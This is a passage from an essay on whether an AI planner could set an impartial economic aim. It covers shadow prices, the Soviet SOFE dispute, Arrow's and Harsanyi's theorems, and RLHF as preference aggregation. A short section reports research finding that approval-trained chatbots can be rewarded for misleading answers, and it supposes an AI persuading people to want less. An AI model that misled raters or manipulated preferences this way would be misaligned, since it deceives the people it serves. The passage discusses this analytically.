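Neither quantity can be negative. The weights are the points that the planner awards for each unit of medicine and heating. Three choices of weights give these results:

| Weights (medicine, heating) | Medicine | Heating | Shadow price of labour | Shadow price of steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
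| 3, 1 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |

When medicine counts three times as much as heating, the economy makes only medicine. Fifty units use up all the labour but only half the steel. With one more unit of labour, it could make another half unit of medicine, worth 1.5 points, so the shadow price of labour is 1.5. Another unit of steel would lie unused, so its shadow price is zero. When heating counts three times as much as medicine, the shadow price of steel is 1.5 and that of labour is zero. With equal weights, the best plan uses up both resources. One more unit of labour would then allow 34 units of medicine and 33 of heating, raising the score from 66⅔ to 67.

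The workforce, steel and technology are the same in all three cases. A manager who lets a tonne of steel rust wastes nothing if medicine has the high weight, but wastes the country's most valuable resource if heating does.

Kantorovich later renamed his multipliers "objectively determined valuations". Gardner explains that Kantorovich did so mainly for political reasons, to avoid confusion with Western theories of subjective value and with Marx's theory of value. The name is fair in one respect, because two people who start from the same weights and figures will calculate valuations that fit the same best plan. But people who disagree about the weights can't use the valuations to settle their dispute, because they would have to agree on the weights before calculating the valuations.

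The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch (1966) supported Kantorovich's approach to prices, but in *Rational price fixing in a socialistic society* he told Soviet economists in Moscow that the question of how prices "ought to" be fixed had no meaning until they specified a purpose.

### The Soviet dispute over the criterion

Soviet economists were already arguing about the plan's purpose. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which opened in Moscow in 1963, wanted to extend Kantorovich's approach to the whole country. It called its project the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy (SOFE) and intended it to provide the software for a national computer network. *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (Ericson, 2018) describes SOFE's shadow prices as "critically dependent" on the *optimality criterion*, the Soviet term for what the plan should maximise or minimise.

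Ericson lists several candidates. Katsenelinboigen (1986), in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, adds others from his own experience of working on these methods. The main ones were:

| Proposed aim | Supporters | Source of the priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Most output, or lowest cost, for a required mix of goods | Kantorovich | Political leaders, who set the mix |
| Meeting "rational, scientifically based norms" | Nemchinov | Experts, who set the norms |
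| Least labour for a given list of goods | Novozhilov | Whoever wrote the list |
| Meeting users' demand | Volkonskii | Users, through feedback like that of a market |
| Greatest satisfaction of the people | Katsenelinboigen and others | A measure of social utility |

Novozhilov's criterion appealed to Marxists because it measured every cost in labour. Katsenelinboigen objected that it treated different kinds of labour as if they were the same, much as Mises had objected to Engels. The criterion also took the quantities of final goods as given, so a computer could use it to find how to build 10,000 tanks and 50,000 flats with the least labour, but not to decide whether the country should have fewer tanks and more flats.

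The idea of scientific norms comes closest to the hope that experts could replace politics. But if the country can meet only one of the norms for food and housing, experts cannot tell from the facts which should come first, as Hayek objected. Users' demand depends on who has money to spend, which is also the weakness of Lange's consumer-led version. The last proposal would require planners to combine the satisfactions of millions of people, which raises other problems.

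In practice, Soviet leaders expected to choose the plan's aim themselves. Katsenelinboigen recalls that in the 1930s critics attacked statistical forecasting because a plan was supposed to be a directive expressing the current leaders' interests, which then meant Stalin's. By that standard, an economist who derived the plan from what people wanted was proposing to change who set its aim as well as how it was calculated. Katsenelinboigen thinks many leaders liked mathematical methods because they hoped to make the economy more efficient without sharing power.

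None of the candidates won. Gosplan, the state planning committee, dismissed SOFE's optimal plans as forecasts at best, because they lacked the force of an order. Its officials looked at the calculations in preliminary discussions and then planned as before. In the early 1970s Gosplan reduced its department for mathematical methods to a subdepartment. The planning journal *Planovoe Khoziaistvo* published ten articles under its heading for such methods in 1972, two in 1979 and none after that. In 1983 Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country the following year, attacked the institute in a speech on ideology. Ericson says SOFE withered away during perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s, although several leading reformers had worked on it or taken part in the debates.

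Besides the quarrel over the aim, SOFE had poor data. Ericson counts more than 400 million basic norms for how much of each input a product should need, too many for anyone to take seriously, and the true figures kept changing in ways planners in Moscow could not know. The official accounts covered only about 60% of production for many critical goods. Even if everyone had agreed on the criterion, the computers would have found exact solutions to the wrong problem. Better data would not have ended the quarrel, because the rival criteria implied different uses of even perfect data.

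### Interviewing the politicians

Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969, proposed asking the people in charge for the aim rather than deducing it. He called the objective function a *preference function*, and explained how to find it in a Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings lecture, *Cooperation between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences*. The expert begins with a rough guess based on the country's politics, and improves it by interviewing politicians. A computer then finds the best plan under that function, and the expert shows it to the politicians. If they dislike parts of it, he adjusts the function and tries again. They continue until the politicians accept a plan or the expert has to tell them politely that they can't have everything they want at once.

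The interviews consist of choices between two packages. Frisch tested them in October 1970 on a senior official in Norway's finance ministry. They set a range for each thing the official cared about, including unemployment (from 10,000 people to 23,000) and economic growth (from 6% down to 2%). The questions comparing those two might go like this, with invented answers:

| Question | Package A | Package B | Answer |
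|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | A |
| 2 | 23,000 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | B |
| 3 | 16,500 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | A |
| 4 | 19,750 unemployed, 2% growth | 23,000 unemployed, 6% growth | No preference |

Only one number changes after the first question. The second question is a check, since package B now has the same unemployment as package A and more growth. After that, the expert keeps choosing the midpoint between a number that led to A and a number that led to B. Here the official is indifferent at 19,750, so he would accept 3,250 more people out of work for four more percentage points of growth. Frisch noticed that people take longer to answer as they approach this point, and suggested that an interviewer could use a stopwatch to guess where it lies.

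He told politicians to answer as if Santa Claus were offering them either package. They were to ignore the policies needed to produce it, because otherwise their theories about the economy would get mixed up with what they wanted. This cleverly separates facts from values, but like any vote on ends alone, it leaves out how people feel about the means. Frisch's later rounds could take some of those feelings into account, since the politicians would see a whole plan before they accepted it.

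The Norwegian official's answers were fairly consistent. The ratio of his weights on unemployment and regional income inequality was 0.675 when Frisch compared the two directly, and 0.723 when he calculated it from separate comparisons with growth. But the official also seemed willing to give up a whole percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch explained that the packages had included an enormous trade deficit, which frightened the official. A person's weights can therefore depend on the situation, and a computer that applied the same weights to a country with a healthy trade balance would get the official's wishes badly wrong.

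Frisch had already faced a bigger difficulty. At a conference on planning, the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out that different people and groups have different preference functions. Frisch (1965) readily agreed in *Selection and implementation the econometrics of the future*. His interviews had shown him that a minister of agriculture has different preferences from a minister of education or industry.

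The ministers may have been protecting their own budgets or, like the nurse and the teacher, have seen different people in need. Or they may have known the same facts and weighed them differently. Frisch did not separate these explanations, and his method wasn't meant to, since it can measure what ministers want but not their reasons for wanting it.

Allais also objected to letting the political authorities decide what society should prefer. Frisch, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, answered that nobody had invented any other machinery for steering an economy, and that "some authority has to decide in the end". He took that authority as given, "whatever its nature may be", and in the Lindau lecture he said it could be a democratic parliament or a junta. This sensibly limited the economist's job, but it means an expert could use the method to serve a junta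 as faithfully as a parliament.

Frisch had a more ambitious plan for democracies, in which each party would have its own preference function and would have to admit in public what followed from it. Parliament would then spend most of its time negotiating a compromise function instead of voting on one measure after another, which he called "prehistoric". This could make politics more honest, because a party could not promise low unemployment, stable prices and a trade surplus if the computer found no plan that delivered all three. But Frisch offered no formula for the compromise. He expected politicians and experts to reach it through repeated exchanges, so the politicians would still have to settle their conflict of values themselves.

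### Plans that win under any weights

A defender of the impartial planner can reply that people often don't need to agree on the weights. In the economy with medicine and heating, a plan for 30 units of each leaves a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the steel unused. Anyone who thinks both goods are worth having would prefer the plan for 33.3 of each. A computer can discard the wasteful plan without weighing medicine against heating, just as one found a vaccine plan that did better than the CDC's on every measure.

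The reply goes further, because the plan for 33.3 of each remains the best for any weight on medicine between half and twice the weight on heating. A citizen who counts the two goods equally and one who counts medicine one and a half times as much would want the same plan, despite their different values. A planner could run the calculation with many people's weights, find which value conflicts make no difference to the plan, and ask people to argue only about the rest.

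How many would disappear depends partly on the technology. The best plan stays the same over such a wide range of weights because this economy has only one way to make each good. If engineers found several other ways, each using a different mixture of labour and steel, smaller differences in the weights could change the plan.

It also depends on which weights people regard as plausible. Someone who counts medicine three times as much as heating wants 50 units of medicine and no heating. Most people might call that absurd in a cold winter, but it is less absurd during an epidemic in a warm country. A planner who excludes those weights as unreasonable has made a value judgment, even if nearly everyone shares it.

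A plan can also do well on every measure in the formula while doing harm on one that nobody included. Gardner retells a story about a Leningrad factory that used Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal for railway carriages. The method halved the scrap, which looks like an improvement whatever weight one gives to carriages or to metal. But steel plants in the region relied on that scrap and ran short, and party officials summoned Kantorovich to answer for sabotaging the economy. A planner with a model of the whole region might have foreseen the shortage, but only if somebody had thought to include scrap in the model.

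Finally, the quantities in a plan are totals. Moving from 30 units of each good to 33.3 might mean closing a village clinic, leaving the villagers without their care, and sending its nurses to a larger hospital that treats more patients. The extra medicine and heating would be enough to compensate the villagers, but the planner would do so only if someone had written that requirement into the plan.

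## Can the aim be built from everyone's preferences?

The villagers who lose their clinic would presumably rank that plan low, however much medicine it produces in total. The programmers could instead tell an aligned AI to find out what everyone wants and satisfy those preferences as well as possible, so that they don't have to weigh medicine against heating themselves. Economists use the term *preference aggregation* for turning many people's rankings or levels of satisfaction into one ranking for the group. If an AI could do this without taking a side, its aim would be as impartial as the AI itself.

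### Three plans for three groups

Suppose the AI knows exactly how satisfied three equally large groups would be under each of three plans, and nobody disputes the figures. It could combine them in at least three ways:

| | Farmers | Miners | Nurses | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 | **19** | 72 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | **196** | 4 |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | **5** |

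Plan 1 has the largest sum, plan 2 the largest product and plan 3 the best lowest score. Each method is defensible. Adding treats a gain of one unit as equally valuable whoever receives it. Multiplying favours balanced plans, because a very low score greatly reduces the product. Comparing the lowest scores puts the worst-off group first, as John Rawls proposed in his theory of justice. The Pareto test can't choose between the plans, because switching from any plan to another leaves at least one group worse off. The AI has every fact and no stake in the outcome, but someone still has to tell it which method to use.

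The table also assumes that one unit means the same for a nurse as for a farmer. Suppose the researchers measured the nurses in units three times as large as everyone else's, as if they had recorded one distance in yards and the others in feet. To correct this, they triple the nurses' scores:

| | Farmers | Miners | Nurses | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 216 | 3 |
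| Plan 2 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 26 | **588** | **7** |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 | **27** | 540 | 6 |

Plan 3 now has the largest sum, and plan 2 has the best lowest score. The nurses still rank the plans in the same order, so their choices between plans could not show which table is right. To choose a table, someone has to make an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment about whether one person's gain is larger than another person's loss.

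Plan 2 has the largest product in both tables, because tripling one group's scores triples every product. But the product depends on where each scale starts. If the researchers added 10 to each of the nurses' original scores, the products would be 792, 686 and 540, and plan 1 would have the largest product.

Another way to avoid comparing people is to score everyone's worst plan 0 and best plan 1. The scores then add up to 1 for plan 1, about 1.9 for plan 2 and 1 for plan 3. This gives each group an equal say, even though the farmers gain six units from getting their best plan instead of their worst and the miners gain only one.

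### Arrow's theorem

A planner might hope to do without satisfaction scores and use only people's rankings. The Marquis de Condorcet found a difficulty with this in 1785. Suppose three citizens rank the groups who could get vaccine first:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | Old | Young | Sick |
| Citizen 2 | Young | Sick | Old |
| Citizen 3 | Sick | Old | Young |

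Two of the three citizens rank the old above the young, two rank the young above the sick, and two rank the sick above the old. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever group the planner chooses, most citizens would prefer another.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

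1. **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever rankings people have.
2. **Social ordering:** it always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but never a circle.
3. **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
4. **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
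5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five. A faster computer doesn't help, because the proof covers every possible method.

The theorem applies to unselfish voters too, though people sometimes read it as a result about selfish ones. In his first paper on the subject, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow let people rank whole states of society by "whatever standards" they thought relevant. Someone who believes in equality might rank them by how evenly they spread income. Arrow called rankings based on a person's own consumption *tastes*, and rankings that include general standards of fairness *values*. He thought values mattered most for social welfare. The three citizens could still produce the circle even if none of them cared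 about their own place in the queue.

Arrow thought the problem of combining preferences was very likely to arise if people cared only about their own consumption. Removing self-interest can solve the problem if it makes people's rankings more alike, but Arrow's theorem gives no reason to expect that.

Some patterns of preference avoid this problem. The Stanford entry describes three bears choosing the temperature of their shared porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby likes it warm but would take hot over cold. All three judge the porridge along one scale and like it less the further it is from their favourite temperature. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting never goes in a circle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. A dispute about how much to spend on hospitals might fit this pattern. Some evidence suggests that discussion can bring people's rankings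 closer to it, so an AI that helped people deliberate might make aggregation easier. But options such as giving priority to the old, the young or the sick don't lie along an obvious scale.

A planner could also drop one of the conditions. The fifth is the most controversial, and the Stanford entry finds surprisingly little argument for it. Or people could grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible" instead of ranking them. Ranking the options by their middle grades then satisfies versions of all five conditions. Late in life, Arrow came to see promise in this. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "excellent"; otherwise a close relative of the theorem applies. The planner could also measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Amartya Sen showed that this avoids the impossibility only if the planner can compare strengths between people, which again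 raises the question of how large the nurses' units are.

### The case for adding up

The strongest argument for the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Utilitarians had always added up people's welfare, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that even John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took this step for granted. In 1955, Harsanyi derived it from premises that don't mention addition.

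His argument concerns plans with uncertain results. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

1. The ranking of uncertain plans by how good they are for each person follows the rules of *expected utility theory*. This means that numbers can represent the value of each outcome, so that one plan is better than another if it has a higher average value, weighted by probability.
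2. The ranking by how good the plans are overall follows the same rules.
3. If one plan is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value of a plan must be a weighted sum:

overall value = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

Here u₁ is the plan's value for the first person and a₁ is a positive weight.

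The other methods can choose a plan that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Suppose plan X would give two towns 9 and 1 units of satisfaction, plan Y would give them 1 and 9, and plan Z would give them 4 each. A planner who multiplies the two towns' units gives X and Y a score of 9 and Z a score of 16. Tossing a coin between X and Y also has an expected score of 9, so the planner chooses Z. But both towns would prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected 5 units instead of 4. A planner who looks only at the worse-off town makes the same mistake, if it is one, because the coin toss scores 1 and Z scores 4. A planner who adds the units chooses the coin toss, which has an expected total of 10, compared with 8 for Z.

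An egalitarian can reply that it isn't a mistake. Everyone knows beforehand that the coin toss will leave one town with 9 and the other with 1, and someone who cares about equality has a reason to prevent that even if both towns are willing to gamble. This reply rejects the third premise. The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second. Suppose two patients have equally good claims to the last dose, and giving it to either would be equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that a coin toss is no better than handing the dose to one of them, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

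The third premise also fails if people agree only because they are misinformed. Two towns might both support a gamble because each wrongly expects to win. A well-informed AI could solve this problem by using its own probabilities, but that would not settle the disputes over equality and the coin toss.

Someone who accepts all three premises still has to determine the weights. Greaves agrees with Harsanyi's critics that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that equal weighting then follows "without any additional ethical postulates". But a person who might turn out to be a farmer or a nurse still has to know how a farmer's 12 compares with a nurse's 5. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but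 concluded that people who didn't know their place in society would protect whoever ended up worst off.

Sen and the economist John Weymark also questioned what the numbers measure. Suppose a patient is indifferent between five more years of life for certain and a coin toss between twelve years and none. On Harsanyi's scale, five years are worth half as much to her as twelve. His critics say her indifference may show only that she dislikes risk. Greaves replies that there was no precise scale of well-being before decision theory, so Harsanyi didn't get one wrong and was entitled to propose his own. This is a good defence, but it makes the scale partly a matter of definition, and a different definition could change who gets the medicine.

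In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) argues that it is meaningful to compare how much satisfaction different people would get from something. For example, anyone deciding which friend to give a spare Mozart concert ticket to will consider who would enjoy it most, and few people find that question meaningless. He thought that people differ in what satisfies them because of their genes, upbringing and experience, so someone who knew the psychological laws connecting these with satisfaction could work out how any person would feel in any position. Our present estimates are often wrong, especially about people from other cultures, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

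This is probably the best reason to think that an AI could aggregate preferences better than an official. An AI that understood those laws could use evidence to correct the nurses' units, at least for things like hunger and illness. Harsanyi doubted that anyone could always do this for cultural pleasures, citing admirers of obscure abstract art who may or may not be deceiving themselves. Even perfect measurement would only show which of the two tables was right. Choosing between a sum and a lowest score would still depend on whether people accept Harsanyi's premises. The Americans and Norwegians who divided money between two workers mostly did not act as if they were maximising a total.

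### Whose preferences count?

Arrow and Harsanyi both started from a fixed list of people, so their theorems can't determine who should be on it. The list can matter as much as the formula. If the nurses in the original table live abroad and the planner leaves them out, the products become 72, 49 and 36, and plan 1 wins instead of plan 2. Most governments give more weight to their own citizens than to foreigners. An AI that treated everyone alike would be impartial in one sense, but it would also be siding with cosmopolitans against nationalists.

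Small children can't rank plans for a health service, so adults have to guess what is good for them or leave them out. Animals raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a hen's suffering counts at all, a plan for farming depends heavily on how much it counts, because farmers keep so many hens.

Future people are even harder to account for, because the plan affects how many of them there will be. Harsanyi noted that ranking plans by total or average satisfaction usually gives the same order, but not when the population size can change. Suppose one plan leads to 1,000 people with 10 units of satisfaction each, and another to 3,000 people with 4 each. The second has a higher total, 12,000 against 10,000, but a lower average.

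A planner can't avoid these questions by holding a vote on who should count, since someone must first decide who may vote.

### Which preferences count?

Arrow compared a man who dislikes factory smoke on his land with one who strongly dislikes the existence of "heathenism in Central Africa". Most people would say that only the first dislike should influence policy, but both are preferences, and we can't distinguish them by their form. Arrow did not object to leaving some preferences out, but he insisted that deciding which ones are relevant "is itself a value judgment".

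A planner could count what people want now or, as Yudkowsky proposed, what they would want if they knew more. The second approach works well for a patient who refuses a vaccine because she thinks it contains poison. But if she refuses it for religious reasons, people will disagree about whether knowing more would include accepting the planner's view of her religion.

A powerful AI could also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. *RLHS* (2025) examines a mild version of this problem in chatbots. People rating an answer often have to predict how well its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Training on immediate approval can therefore reward misleading answers. *RLHS* proposes simulating what would happen next and collecting the feedback afterwards. In the paper's comparisons, chatbots trained this way served users' underlying interests better.

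Hindsight helps when someone wanted a good result and got a bad one, but it may not help if the AI changes what they count as good. Suppose an AI persuades the nurses to be content with very little, and their satisfaction with plan 1 rises from 1 to 6. Plan 1 then has the largest sum, the largest product and the best lowest score, although the nurses receive the same as before. Lange had noticed that a television industry creates its own demand. A planner that gets its aim from people's satisfaction has an incentive to create demand for whatever is easiest to supply. To prevent this, its designers would have to say which ways of changing people's minds, such as education and advertising, are legitimate.

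### How chatbots already combine preferences

AI companies already aggregate preferences when they train chatbots, though not usually to allocate goods. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes current methods of alignment as "at their core, preference aggregation systems". The most familiar is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
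2. The company trains a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices.
3. It trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without straying too far from how it behaved before.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's score increases relative to B's. Each answer has only one score, whoever is judging, so if one person prefers A and another prefers B, the model treats their disagreement as random variation around a shared opinion.

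Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This is a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, and here it means an answer's average chance of beating the others. Suppose three people out of five rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A:

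| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to B. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) lists this kind of conflict with the majority among the known faults of such training. But the conflict isn't always a fault. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. This can protect minorities but also reward bland answers.

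The influence of answer C is harder to defend. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%, and C may only be a clumsier wording of B that everyone ranks just below B. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-copies are common, because the answers people compare come from a language model, which often produces the same answer in slightly different words. The number of copies can therefore affect which opinion wins, which Arrow's fifth condition forbids. Many companies also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule, even if engineers think of it as cleaning the data, and A would win under the new rule.

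It also matters who does the comparing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't express society's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school leavers on college. Most of its users are well off and have no interest in the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for well-off users but seriously harms students who need the money.

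Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed detecting such cases by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The method detected the conflict between the two aims without having it specified in advance. It would alert a planner to a disagreement but would not resolve it.

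### How far from average satisfaction?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how badly such training can fail by a utilitarian's own standard. They call the single person implied by the reward model a "mythical user", and define a method's *distortion* as:

best possible average satisfaction ÷ average satisfaction the method achieves

Distortion measures the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the satisfaction they could have had.

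The college chatbot example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the better-off 80% of users get 0.6 units of satisfaction from essay tips and 0.5 from information about the grant, while the other 20% get nothing from the tips and 1 unit from the grant information. On average, the tips give 0.48 and the grant information 0.6. The outcome of the votes depends on how reliably people choose the option they like better, which Gölz and colleagues represent by a number β. If β is 2, people choose erratically, and the better-off users pick the tips only 55% of the time because they only slightly prefer them. The tips win 46% of all comparisons, so the grant information correctly comes first. If β is 10, the same users pick the tips 73% of the time. The tips then win 58% of comparisons and wrongly come first, because when people choose more reliably, their choices show less about how strong their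 preferences are.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. For a β of 10, this means no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best possible average. Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least roughly β, about twice that bound. If the chatbot must also stay close to its earlier behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even be unlimited for some ways of choosing the pairs people compare.

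An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. For the three citizens whose preferences went in a circle, it would choose the old, the young and the sick each a third of the time.

Worst cases may be rare, and Halpern and colleagues note that this kind of training has worked well on tasks where the judges largely agree. The results of Gölz and colleagues also depend on comparing satisfaction across people, since they put everyone's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same β. If one person is more decisive than another but their feelings are equally strong, her choices will make her feelings look stronger.

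Good average results can also hide poor results for a minority. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore looks at why losses differ between participants or groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once, such as women, pensioners and rural voters.

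Some researchers would rather not combine preferences at all. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes proposals to let different groups set their own aims for an AI. This works better for chatbots than for allocating scarce vaccine doses, since a religious user and an atheist can each have a chatbot that respects their views.

### Are preferences the right starting point?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the project at an earlier stage, arguing that preferences are not basic facts about people. People construct them from reasons and values, often while making the choice, and may have no settled ranking of two very different goods. A score that treats a preference as fixed and complete therefore contains invented information. Expected utility theory also requires preferences to be consistent but sets no standard for which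 ones are acceptable, so a bigot's preferences meet its requirements if they are consistent.

One proposal is to align each AI with standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in its work. An AI that runs a vaccination programme might have to ignore whether a patient was rude to staff, even if most residents would enjoy seeing him wait. Those residents might still agree that this was the right standard for the job.

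A defender of aggregation could answer that this agreement is also a preference. Arrow's rankings can include people's views about fair standards, so an AI could count those views and ignore the wish to see the man punished. This is right in principle, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that current training mixes views about standards with other preferences. Someone who marks one answer as more polite is applying a particular standard, but their choice may train the reward model to score that answer as better overall.

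*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target but finds negotiation inadequate. It argues that preferences can be consistent and accepted by a community as legitimate yet still do a society great harm, and that people who hold them may endorse them in a negotiation. This objection is strongest when the victims are absent from the negotiation or have too little power to refuse. The paper proposes a floor, a minimum standard that no agreement may breach. The floor would protect the victims, but it could not depend on everyone's consent, because the people it was meant to restrain could then veto it.

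## Could an AI obtain the knowledge?

A planner with a settled formula and a settled list of people to count still needs facts. It can't compare plans for the village clinic without knowing how many patients the clinic treats and how far they can travel. Hayek thought no central body could gather such facts for a whole economy, because they are scattered among people who often can't put them into words.

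Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the Financial Times, argued in August 2026 that AI may have changed this. In *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), INDEP, a network of people who favour democratic planning, reprints his claim that a planned economy was "never remotely realistic — until now". Others made a similar claim for ordinary computers decades earlier, and their work is more specific about what a machine would have to do.

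### How long a plan takes to compute

The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott have worked out a method in some detail. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, propose costing every product by the labour that goes into it, including the labour that made its materials. This is awkward because products go into each other. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 8 hours of work and half a tonne of coal, while a tonne of coal takes 3 hours of work and a tenth of a tonne of steel:

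steel = 8 + (0.5 × coal)

coal = 3 + (0.1 × steel)

The answer is 10 hours for steel and 4 for coal. A computer can find it by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If it starts with the direct labour alone, 8 and 3, the formulas give 9.5 and 3.8, then 9.9 and 3.95, getting closer to 10 and 4 each time. Similar equations show how much steel and coal the country must produce to end up with a given list of finished goods.

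A real economy has far more than two products. Cottrell and Cockshott took a figure of 10 million, an estimate for the Soviet Union, and worked out how long a supercomputer from the mid-1980s would need:

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Solve all the equations exactly | 1.5 million years |
| Guess and correct, 20 rounds | 3 years |
| The same, ignoring inputs that a product does not use | 17 minutes |

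The last step saves so much because they assume that an average product directly uses only about 100 of the others.

According to Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), Cockshott later projected that a modern supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes. He and others had tried such methods only on small invented economies. Dapprich's planning model sets totals for whole sectors, and he and Greenwood accept that planning for individual firms would be much harder.

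Estimates of the computing time needed differ widely. In 2013 Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the 500 most powerful supercomputers together would need about 10.5 quintillion years to work out how to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion consumers. Cottrell answered with a method that would take one machine about five minutes. Cwik and Engelhardt then corrected errors in both calculations, added production to the problem, and concluded that supercomputers are still not powerful enough.

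But a planner may not need a computer to decide what each person receives. Cottrell and Cockshott would let people choose for themselves. Workers would earn certificates for their hours and spend them in shops, where a public authority would adjust prices by trial and error, much as in Lange's model. The planners would then compare each price with the labour cost. If a coat takes 10 hours to make and people pay 12 for it, the next plan should include more coats. If they pay only 8, it should include fewer. The country would divide its labour between investment, public services and private consumption through democratic politics, not through what people buy in the shops.

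Many of Hayek's followers consider the computer's speed a side issue. They think the planners could not write down the equations, because nobody could tell them the true figures for steel and coal.

### Which facts a planner can collect

Cockshott and Cottrell answered Hayek point by point in *Information and Economics* (1997). They object to his phrase "single mind", since even Stalin's admirers never claimed that he drew up the five-year plans himself. Administrators have kept their knowledge in written records since ancient Sumer, and computers can combine more records than any person could read. Hayek gave the example of a man who knows of a half-empty ship. Airline booking systems now give travel agents similar knowledge by showing them the free seats on flights all over the world.

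They also accept that some knowledge is too local to be worth collecting, such as which worker in a factory is best at which task. The factory can use that knowledge itself to meet a target set by the planners, as a plant owned by a large company already does.

Cockshott and Cottrell's criticism of prices is stronger. Hayek wrote that users of tin need to know only that it has become scarcer. They reply that the sensible response depends on why tin is scarce. If miners are on strike, a canning firm should probably wait, but if the mines are running out, it should invest in glass jars. A firm in a market can read about the strike, but then it needs more information than Hayek said, and some of that information is easy to put in a central database.

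Boettke and colleagues argue that labour time gives planners no objective unit to calculate with. The labour needed for a tonne of coal depends on how much coal the country mines, since miners may have to dig deeper for the last tonne than for the first. Planners therefore can't know how much labour a tonne takes until they know how much coal to produce, and they can't decide how much to produce until they know how much labour it takes. This is a difficulty for anyone who treats the labour per tonne as fixed, but a computer could recalculate it each time the quantity changes. Dapprich replaces labour time with shadow prices, which also reflect the scarcity of things like land and ore.

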